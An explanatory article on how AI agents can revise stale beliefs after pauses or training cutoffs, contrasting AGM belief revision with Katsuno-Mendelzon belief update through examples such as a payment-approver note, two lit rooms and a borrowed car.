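# How AI agents should revise their beliefs after time has passed and the world has changed

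## Why does a pause or an old training cutoff make an agent's beliefs unreliable?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, reading a mailbox, editing files or sending invoices for payment. Some agents now manage schedules, applications and plans for weeks or months while their users leave and return, and they act on beliefs about the world throughout. Here, a "belief" is any information the agent treats as true when it answers or acts. The term implies nothing about whether the agent has a mind.

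Some of an agent's beliefs are stale, meaning they were true when the agent formed them but are false now. When new evidence contradicts an old belief, the agent may have been wrong from the start, the world may have changed, or the new evidence may be bad. The agent often can't tell which from the evidence alone. This problem is worst for a resumed agent, which continues earlier work or an earlier conversation after a pause, and for a long-deployed agent, which is still in use well after its training data ended. Logicians and philosophers studied versions of this problem long before language models existed.

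### Where an agent's beliefs come from

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they end up storing a great deal of factual knowledge. *Parametric memory and context*, teaching material from Anthropic, describes this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text. This knowledge stops growing when training stops. The training cutoff is the date after which the model's training data covers little or nothing.

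A model's knowledge can become unreliable before its training data ends. Anthropic publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for each model, which its *Claude Fable 5.1* defines as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, although its training data runs to July 2025 according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains relatively little about its final months.

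A model also gets information from its context. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response" and compares it to working memory. The context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents the user or the software added. Researchers often use "parametric knowledge" for what a model draws from its weights and "contextual knowledge" for what it reads at the time of use, as *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) does.

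Developers use the system prompt to supply facts that a model lacks or gets wrong. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 about an episode in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two models because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The prompt states that Opus 5 has this information "only from this notice" and that things may have developed since. Such a notice can become outdated any time after it is written. Willison also reports that the earlier Claude 4.6 models needed a line in their prompt stating that Donald Trump was president, because they would otherwise deny it. Their training data ran to August 2025, seven months past the inauguration, so having an event in the training data does not guarantee that a model will rely on it.

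Once a conversation ends, the model can no longer access the text in its context unless the software stores it. Agent memory consists of notes or records that the software keeps outside the model and brings back into the context later. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a version that lists the remembered items in the user's settings, where the user can edit or delete them. If nobody edits or deletes an item written in March, it comes back in September word for word.

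A model can also get information through tools. It writes a request in a fixed format, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's context. A model can fetch a web page this way, for example, and answer from its text. This often makes up for old knowledge, but tools can return old information too. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that the tool keeps copies of pages and may return an outdated one. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a live mode and an offline mode that searches only saved pages. It cautions that offline results may not include when a page was saved, and advises against using this mode where someone must prove that a source was current.

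Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* illustrates the effect with an engineer's anecdote. Claude kept answering that the messaging service Slack had a limit of 101 rows and 10,000 characters, and cited the official documentation. The live documentation gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The engineer's best guess was that Claude was reading an old saved copy. That would explain why repeated checking did not help, because every check would have returned the same copy.

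### Three gaps in time

The longest gap is usually between a model's training cutoff and its use. Testing and preparation take months, and then people use the model for a year or more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026, a release on 9 June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 9 June 2027, so the model's trained knowledge will be at least sixteen months old by the time Anthropic retires it. New models also have out-of-date knowledge. All four current models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have a cutoff of June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026.

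Old models also stay in service partly because people want to continue work they started with them. The November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the system prompt for a model whose reliable knowledge ends in January 2026, gives this as one reason the model remains available. The prompt tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date.

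An agent's beliefs can also become unreliable between sessions. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user, Mary, who books a medical check-up for 6 May through an assistant. The assistant stores the date along with advice to fast beforehand and rest early. On 5 June she returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan her evening. The stored record is still accurate, since she did book a check-up for 6 May, but the appointment is no longer "upcoming". Su and colleagues call it "passed-unresolved", because the record doesn't show whether Mary attended, missed or moved it. The assistant would therefore be wrong to tell her to fast that night or to assume that the check-up took place.

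The shortest gap falls within a single piece of work, between checking a fact and acting on it. Computer security has long called this gap "time of check to time of use." *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents: an agent reads the state of, say, a calendar in one step and in a later step acts as if that state still held. Part of the delay is the time the model takes to decide what to do next. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that a web page can change during that time, and the click lands on whatever the page has become. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between observation and action across ten desktop tasks. These papers mostly concern attackers who exploit the interval, but a colleague who edits the same calendar can cause the same error.

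### An idle model has no clock

A person who returns from six months' leave knows roughly how long it lasted, but a model has no comparable sense of elapsed time because no computation connects one request to the next. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the service as stateless by default, meaning the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every request. (A newer feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but it expires five minutes after the last request.) During a long pause, the agent is just a stored transcript and some notes, plus a set of weights that may be in use for other people's requests. Its beliefs do not weaken or get marked as uncertain during that time.

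The text also doesn't reveal the delay. If the software sends the transcript back with the same new message after six seconds or after six months, the model's input is identical unless something in the text gives the time. Models register the order of tokens, the word fragments they process, but *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that position in a text is not elapsed time. It gives examples of what can change in the meantime: background jobs finish, usage quotas reset, deadlines pass, and a saved copy of some data that was good a minute ago may need replacing after an hour. The same task description can therefore call for different actions depending on the elapsed time, which the description doesn't include.

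The agent must either be given that number or infer it. The simplest way to provide it is to write the date into the context. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's consumer apps do this at the start of every conversation, but those prompts do not apply to agents that developers build on its API. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes the current date through a single placeholder a few lines from the end. If a developer leaves out such a line, the agent has no stated date. Writing the date only when the conversation begins and never refreshing it may be worse, because a transcript resumed in September could still give the date as 1 March.

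Software can also put a time stamp on each message or give the agent a clock to consult. Without these, the agent can look for clues, such as the date on a new email or an unfamiliar version number in a program. If it finds none, it can only guess how much time has passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, argue that agents assume by default that nothing around them has changed between messages. The paper describes two resulting errors: reusing an outdated observation, and looking up again something that hardly changes, like the radius of the Earth.

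Even an agent that knows the correct date still has to compare it with the date of each belief and decide how much the elapsed time matters for that belief. This is hard if the agent is relying on an undated note.

### Who approves payments?

Suppose an office assistant agent handles a company's invoices. Its operator pauses it on 1 March 2026 and resumes it on 1 September 2026, 184 days later. Its notes include the line "Rosa approves payments." The mailbox contains a new message, apparently from a colleague, who writes that Malik approves payments but doesn't mention a handover or give a reason.

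The weights are of little use here because the training data is unlikely to cover who approves payments at this company. That is true whether the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ended in August 2025, or the operator switched to Claude Fable 5.1, which came out the day the agent resumed and has training data up to June 2026, later than the note. The weights can still contribute background, for instance that staff change jobs and that fraudsters impersonate colleagues.

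Three explanations are possible. The note may always have been wrong, perhaps because whoever briefed the agent confused Rosa, who prepares payments, with Malik, who approves them. The approver may have changed during the pause. Or the message may be mistaken or forged, and Rosa still approves payments. Whether the agent should keep some of its other beliefs also depends on which explanation it accepts.

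| What else the agent believes | If the note was always wrong | If the approver changed | If the message is mistaken or forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoices Rosa approved in February had valid approval | In doubt, since she may have had no authority | Still true | Still true |
| Lena signs contracts (a note from the same briefing) | In doubt, since the briefing contained an error | Probably true in March, possibly out of date now | No new reason for doubt |
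| A supplier has new bank details (from the sender of the message about Malik) | No new reason for doubt | No new reason for doubt | In doubt, so any payment should wait |
| Today's invoice goes to | Malik | Malik | Rosa |

The bottom row shows why the difference is easy to miss. An agent that replaces "Rosa" with "Malik" will send today's invoice to the right person whether the note was always wrong or the approver changed. The mistake surfaces later, for example when an auditor asks who could approve payments in February. If the approver has changed since then, an agent that overwrote the note will wrongly answer "Malik". If the note was never true, an agent that kept it as correct history will treat Rosa's approvals as valid when she had no authority to give them. Logicians call it belief revision when an agent corrects a note that was never true, and belief update when it records a change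 in the world.

The agent also doesn't know when or why the approver changed. The handover could have happened on any of those 184 days, so the agent can't tell whether an invoice that Rosa signed on 10 June had valid approval. If she left the company, the notes about her telephone number and her other duties are probably out of date too, but if she only passed on this one task, they may all still be correct.

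Neither a mistaken message nor a forged one gives the agent reason to change its note about Rosa. If a colleague got a name wrong, they need a correction, but their other messages are still almost as credible as before. If the message was forged, the agent has reason to doubt everything from the same account, including messages it has already acted on, and someone at the company needs to be told. The pause makes forgery harder to spot because an agent that has been away for six months doesn't know whether Malik is a new manager or made up.

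The explanations can also combine. Rosa may have handed over to a third person, in which case both the note and the message are wrong about the current approver. Or the two may not conflict at all, if Rosa approves small payments and Malik large ones. The wording of the message will rarely show which explanation is right, but the time elapsed affects how likely each one is. If the message had arrived six seconds after the agent checked with Rosa, an error or a forgery would be much more likely than a change of approver. After six months, a change is quite ordinary.

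## How does learning about a fixed world differ from learning that the world has changed?

Suppose the agent that handles invoices has found out whether its note about Rosa was always wrong or the approver changed during its pause. It still has to decide which of its other beliefs to keep, and logicians have worked out a separate theory for each case. Both theories assume that the agent knows which case it is in. They also assume that the new information is true, so they don't cover the forged message.

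The theory of belief revision covers beliefs that were wrong from the start. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published its standard form, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, trace the theory to the philosophy of science, where the question was how a scientist should change a theory after a surprising result. The laws of physics stay the same during the experiment, so a result that conflicts with the scientist's beliefs means that the scientist had something wrong. AGM is still the dominant approach to belief change, according to Almeida and Casals (2026) in *From Doyle to AGM*, although an exact revision can take too long to compute when an agent has many beliefs.

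The theory of belief update grew out of work on databases. If the records place Table 7 in Office 1 and a clerk enters "Table 7 is in Office 2", someone has probably moved the table. In 1985, Keller and Winslett distinguished this kind of change from the correction of an error. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that the AGM rules "must be drastically modified to describe update". One of their examples is the database instruction to increase Joe's salary by 5%, which does not imply that the old figure was a mistake.

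### The rules for revision

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains every sentence the agent believes and everything that follows from those sentences. Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X. K + φ is the result of adding the sentence φ to K and drawing the consequences. This works well unless φ contradicts K, in which case K + φ contains every sentence, because every sentence follows from a contradiction. K ∗ φ is the result of revising K by φ, which may involve giving up old beliefs.

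The theory consists of eight postulates, which are conditions that any rational method of revision should meet. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ↔ means "if and only if", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. A ⊨ in front of a sentence means that it is true by logic alone.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | K ∗ φ = Cn(K ∗ φ) | The revised beliefs include everything that follows from them. |
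| R2 | φ ∈ K ∗ φ | The agent accepts the new information. |
| R3 | K ∗ φ ⊆ K + φ | The agent adds only what its old beliefs and the new information jointly imply. |
| R4 | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ φ | If the new information doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them. |
| R5 | K ∗ φ = Cn(⊥) if and only if ⊨ ¬φ | The revised beliefs are inconsistent only if the new information contradicts itself. |
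| R6 | If ⊨ φ ↔ ψ, then K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ | The wording of the new information makes no difference. |
| R7 | K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K ∗ φ) + ψ | Learning φ and ψ together yields nothing beyond revising by φ and then adding ψ. |
| R8 | If ¬ψ ∉ K ∗ φ, then (K ∗ φ) + ψ ⊆ K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) | If ψ is compatible with the beliefs revised by φ, learning both together yields everything that revising by φ and then adding ψ would. |

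Together, R3 and R4 make revision a matter of simply adding the new information whenever it is compatible with the old beliefs. If it conflicts with them, the postulates don't determine which beliefs the agent should give up. Suppose the agent believes that Rosa approves payments and that Rosa works in finance, and then learns that nobody in finance approves payments. It must give up at least one of its two original beliefs, but giving up either one can satisfy all eight postulates.

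The outcome depends on how plausible the agent finds the alternatives. Logicians call these possible worlds, each a complete way things could be. The agent thinks the real world is one of those in which all its beliefs are true. Friedman and Halpern summarise the well-known result that an agent obeying the AGM postulates behaves as if it had ranked all possible worlds by plausibility, with the worlds it believes possible at the top. To revise by φ, it takes the highest-ranked worlds in which φ is true.

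### The rules for update

Katsuno and Mendelzon write an agent's beliefs as one sentence instead of a set of sentences, which makes no practical difference when the language has finitely many basic facts. In their postulates, K is that sentence and K ⋄ φ is the result of updating it by φ. X ⊨ Y means that Y follows from X, and X ≡ Y means that each follows from the other.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
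|---|---|---|
| U1 | K ⋄ φ ⊨ φ | The agent accepts the new information. |
| U2 | If K ⊨ φ, then K ⋄ φ ≡ K | If the agent already believed φ, its beliefs stay the same. |
| U3 | If K and φ are each consistent, so is K ⋄ φ | Consistent beliefs and consistent information give a consistent result. |
| U4 | If K₁ ≡ K₂ and φ₁ ≡ φ₂, then K₁ ⋄ φ₁ ≡ K₂ ⋄ φ₂ | Wording makes no difference. |
| U5 | (K ⋄ φ) ∧ ψ ⊨ K ⋄ (φ ∧ ψ) | If a world is a possible outcome of updating by φ, and ψ is true in it, it is also a possible outcome of updating by φ and ψ together. |
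| U6 | If K ⋄ φ ⊨ ψ and K ⋄ ψ ⊨ φ, then K ⋄ φ ≡ K ⋄ ψ | If updating by either sentence leads the agent to believe the other, both updates give the same result. |
| U7 | If K is complete, (K ⋄ φ) ∧ (K ⋄ ψ) ⊨ K ⋄ (φ ∨ ψ) | For an agent with a belief about every fact, a world that is a possible outcome of both updates is a possible outcome of updating by "φ or ψ". |
| U8 | (K₁ ∨ K₂) ⋄ φ ≡ (K₁ ⋄ φ) ∨ (K₂ ⋄ φ) | The agent updates each possibility separately and then pools the results. |

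Many of these postulates closely match AGM ones, but U8 has no AGM counterpart. Under U8, an agent that thinks the real world is one of two possible worlds must work out what the change would do to each and keep both results.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, set out Katsuno and Mendelzon's main theorem, which describes the same idea in terms of possible worlds. Each world has its own ordering of all the worlds by how close they are to it, and every world is closest to itself. To update by φ, the agent replaces each world it believes possible with the closest worlds in which φ is true, then collects the results. In Winslett's version, the closest worlds are those that change no more facts than necessary. (The orderings may leave some worlds unranked against each other. To rule that out, Katsuno and Mendelzon replace U6 and U7 with a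 stronger postulate, U9: if K is complete and K ⋄ φ is compatible with ψ, then K ⋄ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊨ (K ⋄ φ) ∧ ψ.)

Nayak (2011) writes in *Is Revision a Special Kind of Update?* that revision uses one global ordering of the possible worlds, while update uses a family of local ones.

### Two rooms, two lights

*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example in which the two methods lead to different results. An agent stands outside two rooms, A and B, with no passage between them. Each room has a light with a motion-activated switch, and once a light is on, it stays on until someone turns it off by hand. The agent believes the lights are either both on or both off.

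In one version of the story, the agent is certain that nobody has entered either room, and it receives a photograph from a camera in room B that shows the light on. In the other version, the agent watches a robot enter room B instead of receiving a photograph. The robot's movement will turn on the light if it is off, and the robot cannot turn lights off.

| Possible world | Possible at the start? | Possible after the photograph? | Possible after the robot enters? |
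|---|---|---|---|
| Both lights on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both lights off | Yes | No | No |
| Only A's light on | No | No | No |
| Only B's light on | No | No | Yes |

The photograph shows that the lights were not both off, so both must be on. The agent therefore learns that the light in room A is on, although the camera never pointed there. The robot's entry gives no such information. If both lights were on, they still are. If both were off, the robot has turned on B's light and left A dark. The agent now knows that B's light is on but knows no more than before about A's.

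R4 produces the conclusion about room A. The agent believes that A's light is on if and only if B's is. The photograph doesn't contradict anything the agent believes, so R4 requires the agent to keep that belief. R2 adds the belief that B's light is on, and by R1 the agent must also believe what follows, that A's light is on.

U2, the closest counterpart of R4, preserves the old beliefs only if the agent already believed that B's light was on, which it didn't. U8 requires the agent to update the two starting possibilities separately. "Both on" stays the same by U2, and "both off" becomes "only B on" if the closest world is the one where the fewest facts change. Since both outcomes are possible, the agent can no longer believe that the lights match.

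Suppose the invoice agent knows that one person, either Rosa or Malik, approved both payments and refunds in March. If it learns that Malik approved payments in March, it should conclude that he approved refunds too. If it learns instead that the company has since put Malik in charge of payments, it can't tell who approves refunds.

### Inconsistent beliefs

The notes an agent collects over months may contradict each other. Suppose it has noted that the company has exactly one approver, that the approver is Rosa, and that the approver is Malik. These can't all be true, so no possible world matches the agent's beliefs.

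Revision can repair this. The plausibility ranking covers all possible worlds, including those the agent's current beliefs rule out, so there is always a most plausible world in which the new information is true. If the agent learns that Malik is the approver, it moves to the most plausible worlds in which he is. R5 guarantees that the result is consistent.

Update cannot repair inconsistent beliefs, because it works by changing each world the agent believes possible, and inconsistent beliefs leave no possible worlds to change. The postulates lead to the same conclusion. A contradiction implies everything, so inconsistent beliefs already imply the new information, and U2 then requires the agent to leave its beliefs as they are. Bonanno counts this as an important difference between the two theories. Such an agent would have to revise its notes into a consistent account of the past before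 recording what has changed.

### The same example with probabilities

An agent may have degrees of confidence instead of plain beliefs. Suppose it gives a probability of one half each to "both on" and "both off".

After the photograph, it should use conditioning, the standard rule for learning from evidence. The agent sets the probability of every world in which φ is false to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to one:

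P(w | φ) = P(w) / P(φ), for each world w in which φ is true.

"B's light is on" had a probability of one half, all of which came from "both on". Conditioning on it therefore gives "both on" a probability of ½ ÷ ½ = 1.

For the robot, the matching rule is imaging. The philosopher David Lewis introduced it in 1976 as part of an account of the probability of "if" sentences, as Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *Imaging Uncertainty*, recount. Under imaging, each world in which φ is false hands its whole probability to the closest world in which φ is true:

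P_φ(w) = the sum of P(v) over all worlds v whose closest φ-world is w.

"Both on" is its own closest world, so its probability stays at one half. The one half assigned to "both off" moves to "only B on". The probability that A's light is on is still one half, as it was before the robot went in.

The contrast holds even if the agent isn't sure that the lights match. Suppose it assigns probability 0.45 each to "both on" and "both off", and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. Conditioning on B's light being on raises the probability that A's light is on from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. Imaging leaves it at 0.5, because it moves probability only between worlds in which A's light is in the same state.

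Imaging assumes that the agent knows exactly where each world leads. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give a more general formula for actions with uncertain effects:

P′(w) = the sum over all worlds v of P(v) × p(w | v, action),

where p(w | v, action) is the probability that the action turns world v into world w. If the switch in room B works nine times out of ten, the agent that started with one half for each case ends up with 0.5 for "both on", 0.45 for "only B on" and 0.05 for "both off". If a photograph then shows that B's light is on, the agent can condition on that as well, and "both on" rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. The photograph now says a little about room A, since B's light was slightly more likely to be on if both lights had been on from the start.

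Pairing conditioning with revision and imaging with update is a useful guide but not a strict rule. In *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging (Technical Report)*, Rens and Meyer (2017) note that imaging could be used for both revision and update, and they propose a version general enough to define conditioning.

### How much of the difference is real?

Pavlos Peppas and colleagues challenged the contrast between revision and update in 1996. They proved that for any consistent belief set K and any AGM revision method, there is an update method that gives the same result as revising K, whatever the new information is. Bonanno quotes them as saying that "revising K is much the same as updating K".

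Bonanno also concludes, by comparing the postulates, that revision of a given belief set is a special case of update with extra restrictions. For consistent beliefs, six of the eight AGM postulates also hold for update. The other two, R4 and R8, are stricter versions of the update postulates U2 and U9. R4 preserves the old beliefs whenever the new information is compatible with them, whereas U2 preserves them only when the agent already believed the new information. U9 applies only to an agent with a belief about every fact, and R8 has no such limit.

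The two rooms show how this is possible. The update postulates don't fix which worlds are close to each other. If, among the worlds where B's light is on, "both on" were the closest to "both off", then after seeing the robot the agent would conclude that A's light was on, just as it did after the photograph. That ordering would make sense if a single switch controlled both lights.

But this works for only one belief set at a time. Suppose the agent had started certain that both lights were off, and then saw the photograph. If it ranks worlds by how few facts differ from its old beliefs, it should conclude that only B's light is on. If it starts from "both on or both off", the same photograph leads it to "both on". No single update method can give both answers, because U8 requires the result for "both on or both off" to include the result for "both off" alone, which is "only B on".

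The orderings of states in revision and update also mean different things. In revision, the ordering reflects what the agent finds plausible. In update, one state is close to another if the world can easily pass from the first to the second, a point that Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* credits to Peppas and colleagues. For example, an agent may find it very plausible that two lights match and still know that switching one on does not affect the other.

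Bonanno goes further and doubts that either set of postulates describes learning at all. In his analysis, an agent that revises or updates by φ is working out what it already believes would be true if φ were. In his example, he believes that his colleague Louis is afraid of social gatherings. If he supposes that Louis went to yesterday's party, he concludes that Louis was anxious and left early. If he learned that Louis really had gone, he might instead conclude that he had been wrong about Louis, or that Louis was taking medication. This is a good reason not to treat the postulates as a full account of how evidence should change beliefs. The difference between the photograph and the robot remains, but the agent has to recognize it from knowing how the information arose, because the postulates don't specify whether the world is changing.

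### Seeing a change happen

Lang shows that an agent should not always use update when it learns of a change. Suppose an agent believes that exactly one of Alice and Bob is in the office, and then it sees Bob walk out. It should conclude that the office is empty, because Bob was the one inside. Update by "Bob is not in the office" doesn't give this result. U8 requires the agent to also consider the world where Alice was inside. Bob is already out in that world, so nothing changes there, and the agent ends up believing only that Bob is out.

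Update gives the right answer in another case with the same logical form. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a basket that holds either an apple or a banana, but not both. The agent learns that somebody took the banana if it was there. Using update, the agent concludes that the basket now holds either an apple or nothing.

Seeing Bob leave is evidence about where he was before, whereas learning that "somebody took the banana if it was there" reveals nothing about what the basket held. Lang concludes that updating by φ amounts to predicting the effect of an action, "make φ true", that can use any change the rules allow and returns no information about what the world was like beforehand.

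This limits what update can do for a resumed agent. A message that Malik approves payments is an observation, and it may contain information about the past as well as the present. Lang solves this by putting a time on each belief and using revision. Suppose that on Monday, Alice heads the computer science laboratory and Bob heads the mathematics laboratory. On Tuesday the agent learns that one of them has resigned, but not which. On Wednesday it learns that Charles now heads mathematics. If the agent expects heads to keep their jobs unless something happens, it can work out that Bob resigned on Tuesday and that Alice still has her job. Ordinary update would leave open whether Alice had resigned.

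Revision can handle a changing world if the sentences are dated, because the truth of a dated sentence doesn't change. As Friedman and Halpern point out, revision requires fixed propositions, not a fixed world. "Rosa approves payments" can become false, but "Rosa approved payments on 1 March 2026" is permanently true or false.

### Objections to the update postulates

Logicians also disagree about whether Katsuno and Mendelzon chose the right postulates for update. *Propositional belief base update and minimal change* (Herzig and Rifi, 1999) compared ten update methods from the literature and found that most of them violated most of the postulates. Herzig and Rifi argued that all but one of the violated postulates were undesirable, but they also accepted only two of the ten methods.

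One of their objections concerns information containing "or". Suppose both rooms are dark and the agent learns that a robot has entered at least one of them. The robot may have entered both, so both lights may be on. A method that changes as few facts as possible rules this out, because one light is enough to make "A's light or B's light is on" true. The method effectively treats "or" as "one or the other but not both".

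Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues trace the problem to U5, and the two-room example shows why. Suppose the agent updates by "A's light or B's light is on" and correctly keeps "both on" as a possible outcome. A's light is on in that outcome, so U5 makes it a possible outcome of updating by "A's light is on" alone. The agent would then have to allow that a robot that entered only room A might have turned on the light in room B. To avoid this absurd result while keeping U5, the agent would have to wrongly rule out "both on" in the first update.

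U2 has a similar problem. If A's light is on, the agent already believes that at least one light is on, so U2 requires it to change nothing when it learns that the robot has entered at least one room. It continues to believe that B is dark, even though the robot may have gone into B. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues also object that U2 doesn't allow for states that a system passes through and leaves immediately without any outside cause. They question U3 as well, because some changes are impossible. An agent that believes someone is dead should perhaps fail to update by "this person is alive".

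Following Herzig and Rifi, Lang lists U1, U3, U8 and, to a lesser extent, U4 as the fairly uncontroversial postulates. The agent treats "both on" and "both off" separately when the robot enters room B because of U8, so the main contrast with revision doesn't depend on the disputed postulates.

Some researchers have replaced minimal change with a method in which the agent first forgets everything the new information concerns, then adds the new information. This handles "or" correctly. If both rooms were dark and a robot entered at least one, the agent forgets the state of both lights and then accepts that at least one is on. But the method can discard too much. If A's light was already on, the agent forgets that too and considers it possible that only B's light is on now, although the robot can't turn lights off. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a refinement that discards less by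 treating a fact and its negation separately.

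## What if the agent cannot tell whether it was wrong or the world changed?

The agent outside the two rooms knew whether it was looking at a photograph or watching a robot, so it knew whether to revise or update. A resumed agent may have only a message that conflicts with its notes. In Friedman and Halpern's framework, the agent doesn't have to choose between the two operations. It ranks whole histories of the world by plausibility and uses evidence to rule some out.

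### Ranking whole histories

A history, or "run", specifies the state of the world at every moment and everything the agent has observed by then. The agent starts with a plausibility ordering over all runs. This resembles a probability distribution, except that the values can be mere ranks and some may not be comparable. When the agent observes something, it discards every run in which it would not have made that observation and leaves the order of the rest unchanged. It then believes φ if

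Pl(remaining runs in which φ is true now) > Pl(remaining runs in which φ is false now),

where Pl stands for plausibility.

In one example, an agent looks for faults in an electronic circuit and considers a run more plausible the fewer faulty components it contains. If the test results fit a fault in component 1, a fault in component 3, or faults in both 2 and 7, the agent concludes that either 1 or 3 is faulty, but not both.

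Revision and update both discard runs in this way, but they differ in what the agent assumes beforehand. In revision, the agent assumes that no sentence it reasons about changes its truth value during a run, and it can compare the plausibility of any two sets of runs. In update, the agent assumes that sentences can become true or false in any order, and it compares two histories at the first moment they diverge. It prefers the one with the smaller change at that moment, whatever happens later. It does not compare histories with different starting points.

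Friedman and Halpern find several strong assumptions behind Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update:

- Every sequence of states is possible. If the agent thinks Mr Bond may be dead and then sees him alive, it should conclude that he never died. Update makes it allow for the possibility that he came back to life.
- An observation carries no information beyond its own truth. But someone trekking in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston has probably also learned that there is television in Nepal. (Revision makes this assumption too.)
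- Unusual events happen as late as possible. This follows from comparing histories at their first difference.

Their representation of both theories also assumes that the agent knows what time it is, which a resumed agent may not.

The preference for late changes leads to a poor answer in their borrowed-car example. At time 1, a woman parks her car outside her house with a full tank. At time 2 she is indoors and can't see it. At time 3 she finds the car where she left it, and at time 4 she notices the tank is no longer full. If her husband also has keys, he may well have used the car while she was indoors. But that would be an unusual event at time 2, whereas if the fuel simply vanished, nothing unusual happened until time 4. Update therefore leads her to believe that the car never moved and the fuel disappeared between times 3 and 4.

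She can't reconsider time 2 because the result of an update depends only on her current beliefs and the new information. Her beliefs about the car at time 3 are the same as at time 1, so she has to react to the missing fuel as if she had only just parked. Friedman and Halpern concede that this result comes partly from how they represent update, since Katsuno and Mendelzon give no account of sequences of changes. They also prove that an agent with correct beliefs keeps them correct if each observation contains enough information to identify what changed. That condition may be realistic for a database in which clerks record every change, but it is much less so for an agent that has been away.

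Suppose the invoice agent divides its pause into days and ranks histories this way. If it then learned that Malik approves payments, it would date the handover to the last day and treat the invoice Rosa signed on 10 June as validly approved. Putting dates on its beliefs would not help by itself, because the agent would still prefer histories in which the change came late.

### The frame problem and the persistence assumption

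Agents need some default about what stays the same. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that a logical description of an action has to cover everything the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. They called this the frame problem. Moving Table 7 to another office doesn't change the table's colour or who approves payments, but neither fact follows from "Table 7 is now in Office 2". With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 statements about what doesn't change.

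The usual solution is the persistence assumption, the default that a fact stays true until something changes it. The update postulate U2 is a strong form of this default, requiring an agent that already believes the new information to leave all its beliefs unchanged. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, argues that this requirement should not always apply, because an observation may only confirm that an expected change is under way. For example, an agent that believes a train is moving, and sees an hour later that it is still moving, should conclude that the train has changed location.

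A long silence should weaken the default only if the agent might not have heard about a change. If the invoice agent had been running since March and received every staff announcement, six months without news of a handover would be good evidence that Rosa still approves payments. A paused agent would have heard nothing either way, so its silence is not evidence. Its confidence should fall as the pause gets longer, because there was more time for a change, unless the fact is of a kind that hardly ever changes. The agent can recover some of the missing evidence by reading any announcements still in its mailbox.

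### Explaining an observation by error, by events or by both

Boutilier argues that ordinary belief change involves both revision and update. In one of his examples, an agent that manages a warehouse believes from yesterday's forecast that it is snowing on Route 1, so it expects its trucks to be late. One truck arrives on time. Either it got through the snow quickly or it didn't snow. If the agent finds it more plausible that it didn't snow, it should correct its belief about the weather and expect the other trucks on time.

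In Boutilier's model, an explanation consists of an earlier state of the world w, an event e, and the resulting state v. Each part has a rank, which is zero if it is unsurprising and higher the more surprising it is. The rank of an explanation is the sum

κ(w) + μ(e, given w) + κ(v, given w and e),

where κ ranks states and μ ranks events. "Nothing happens" counts as an event. The agent considers every explanation that would make the observation true and believes whatever holds in all those with the lowest total. Adding ranks corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

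For example, someone believes she left her book on the patio (rank 0), but she may have left it inside (rank 1). Rain has rank 1 and the sprinkler rank 2. Both wet the grass, but only rain wets a book on the patio. If she sees wet grass, the best explanation is that the book was on the patio and it rained, so she believes the book is wet. If she then learns that the book is dry, two explanations tie at rank 2. Either the book was outside and the sprinkler came on, or it was inside and it rained, so she no longer knows where the book is. If the sprinkler had rank 3, she would conclude that the book had been inside all along.

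AGM revision is the special case in which no events can occur. Katsuno and Mendelzon's update is a special case in which the agent treats each earlier state as either fully plausible or impossible. An agent that knows which event occurred can still learn about the past. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) proposes that such an agent should change its initial beliefs just enough that the known actions would lead to the observation. For example, if it dips litmus paper into a liquid it believes to be acid and the paper turns blue, it should normally conclude that the liquid was never acid.

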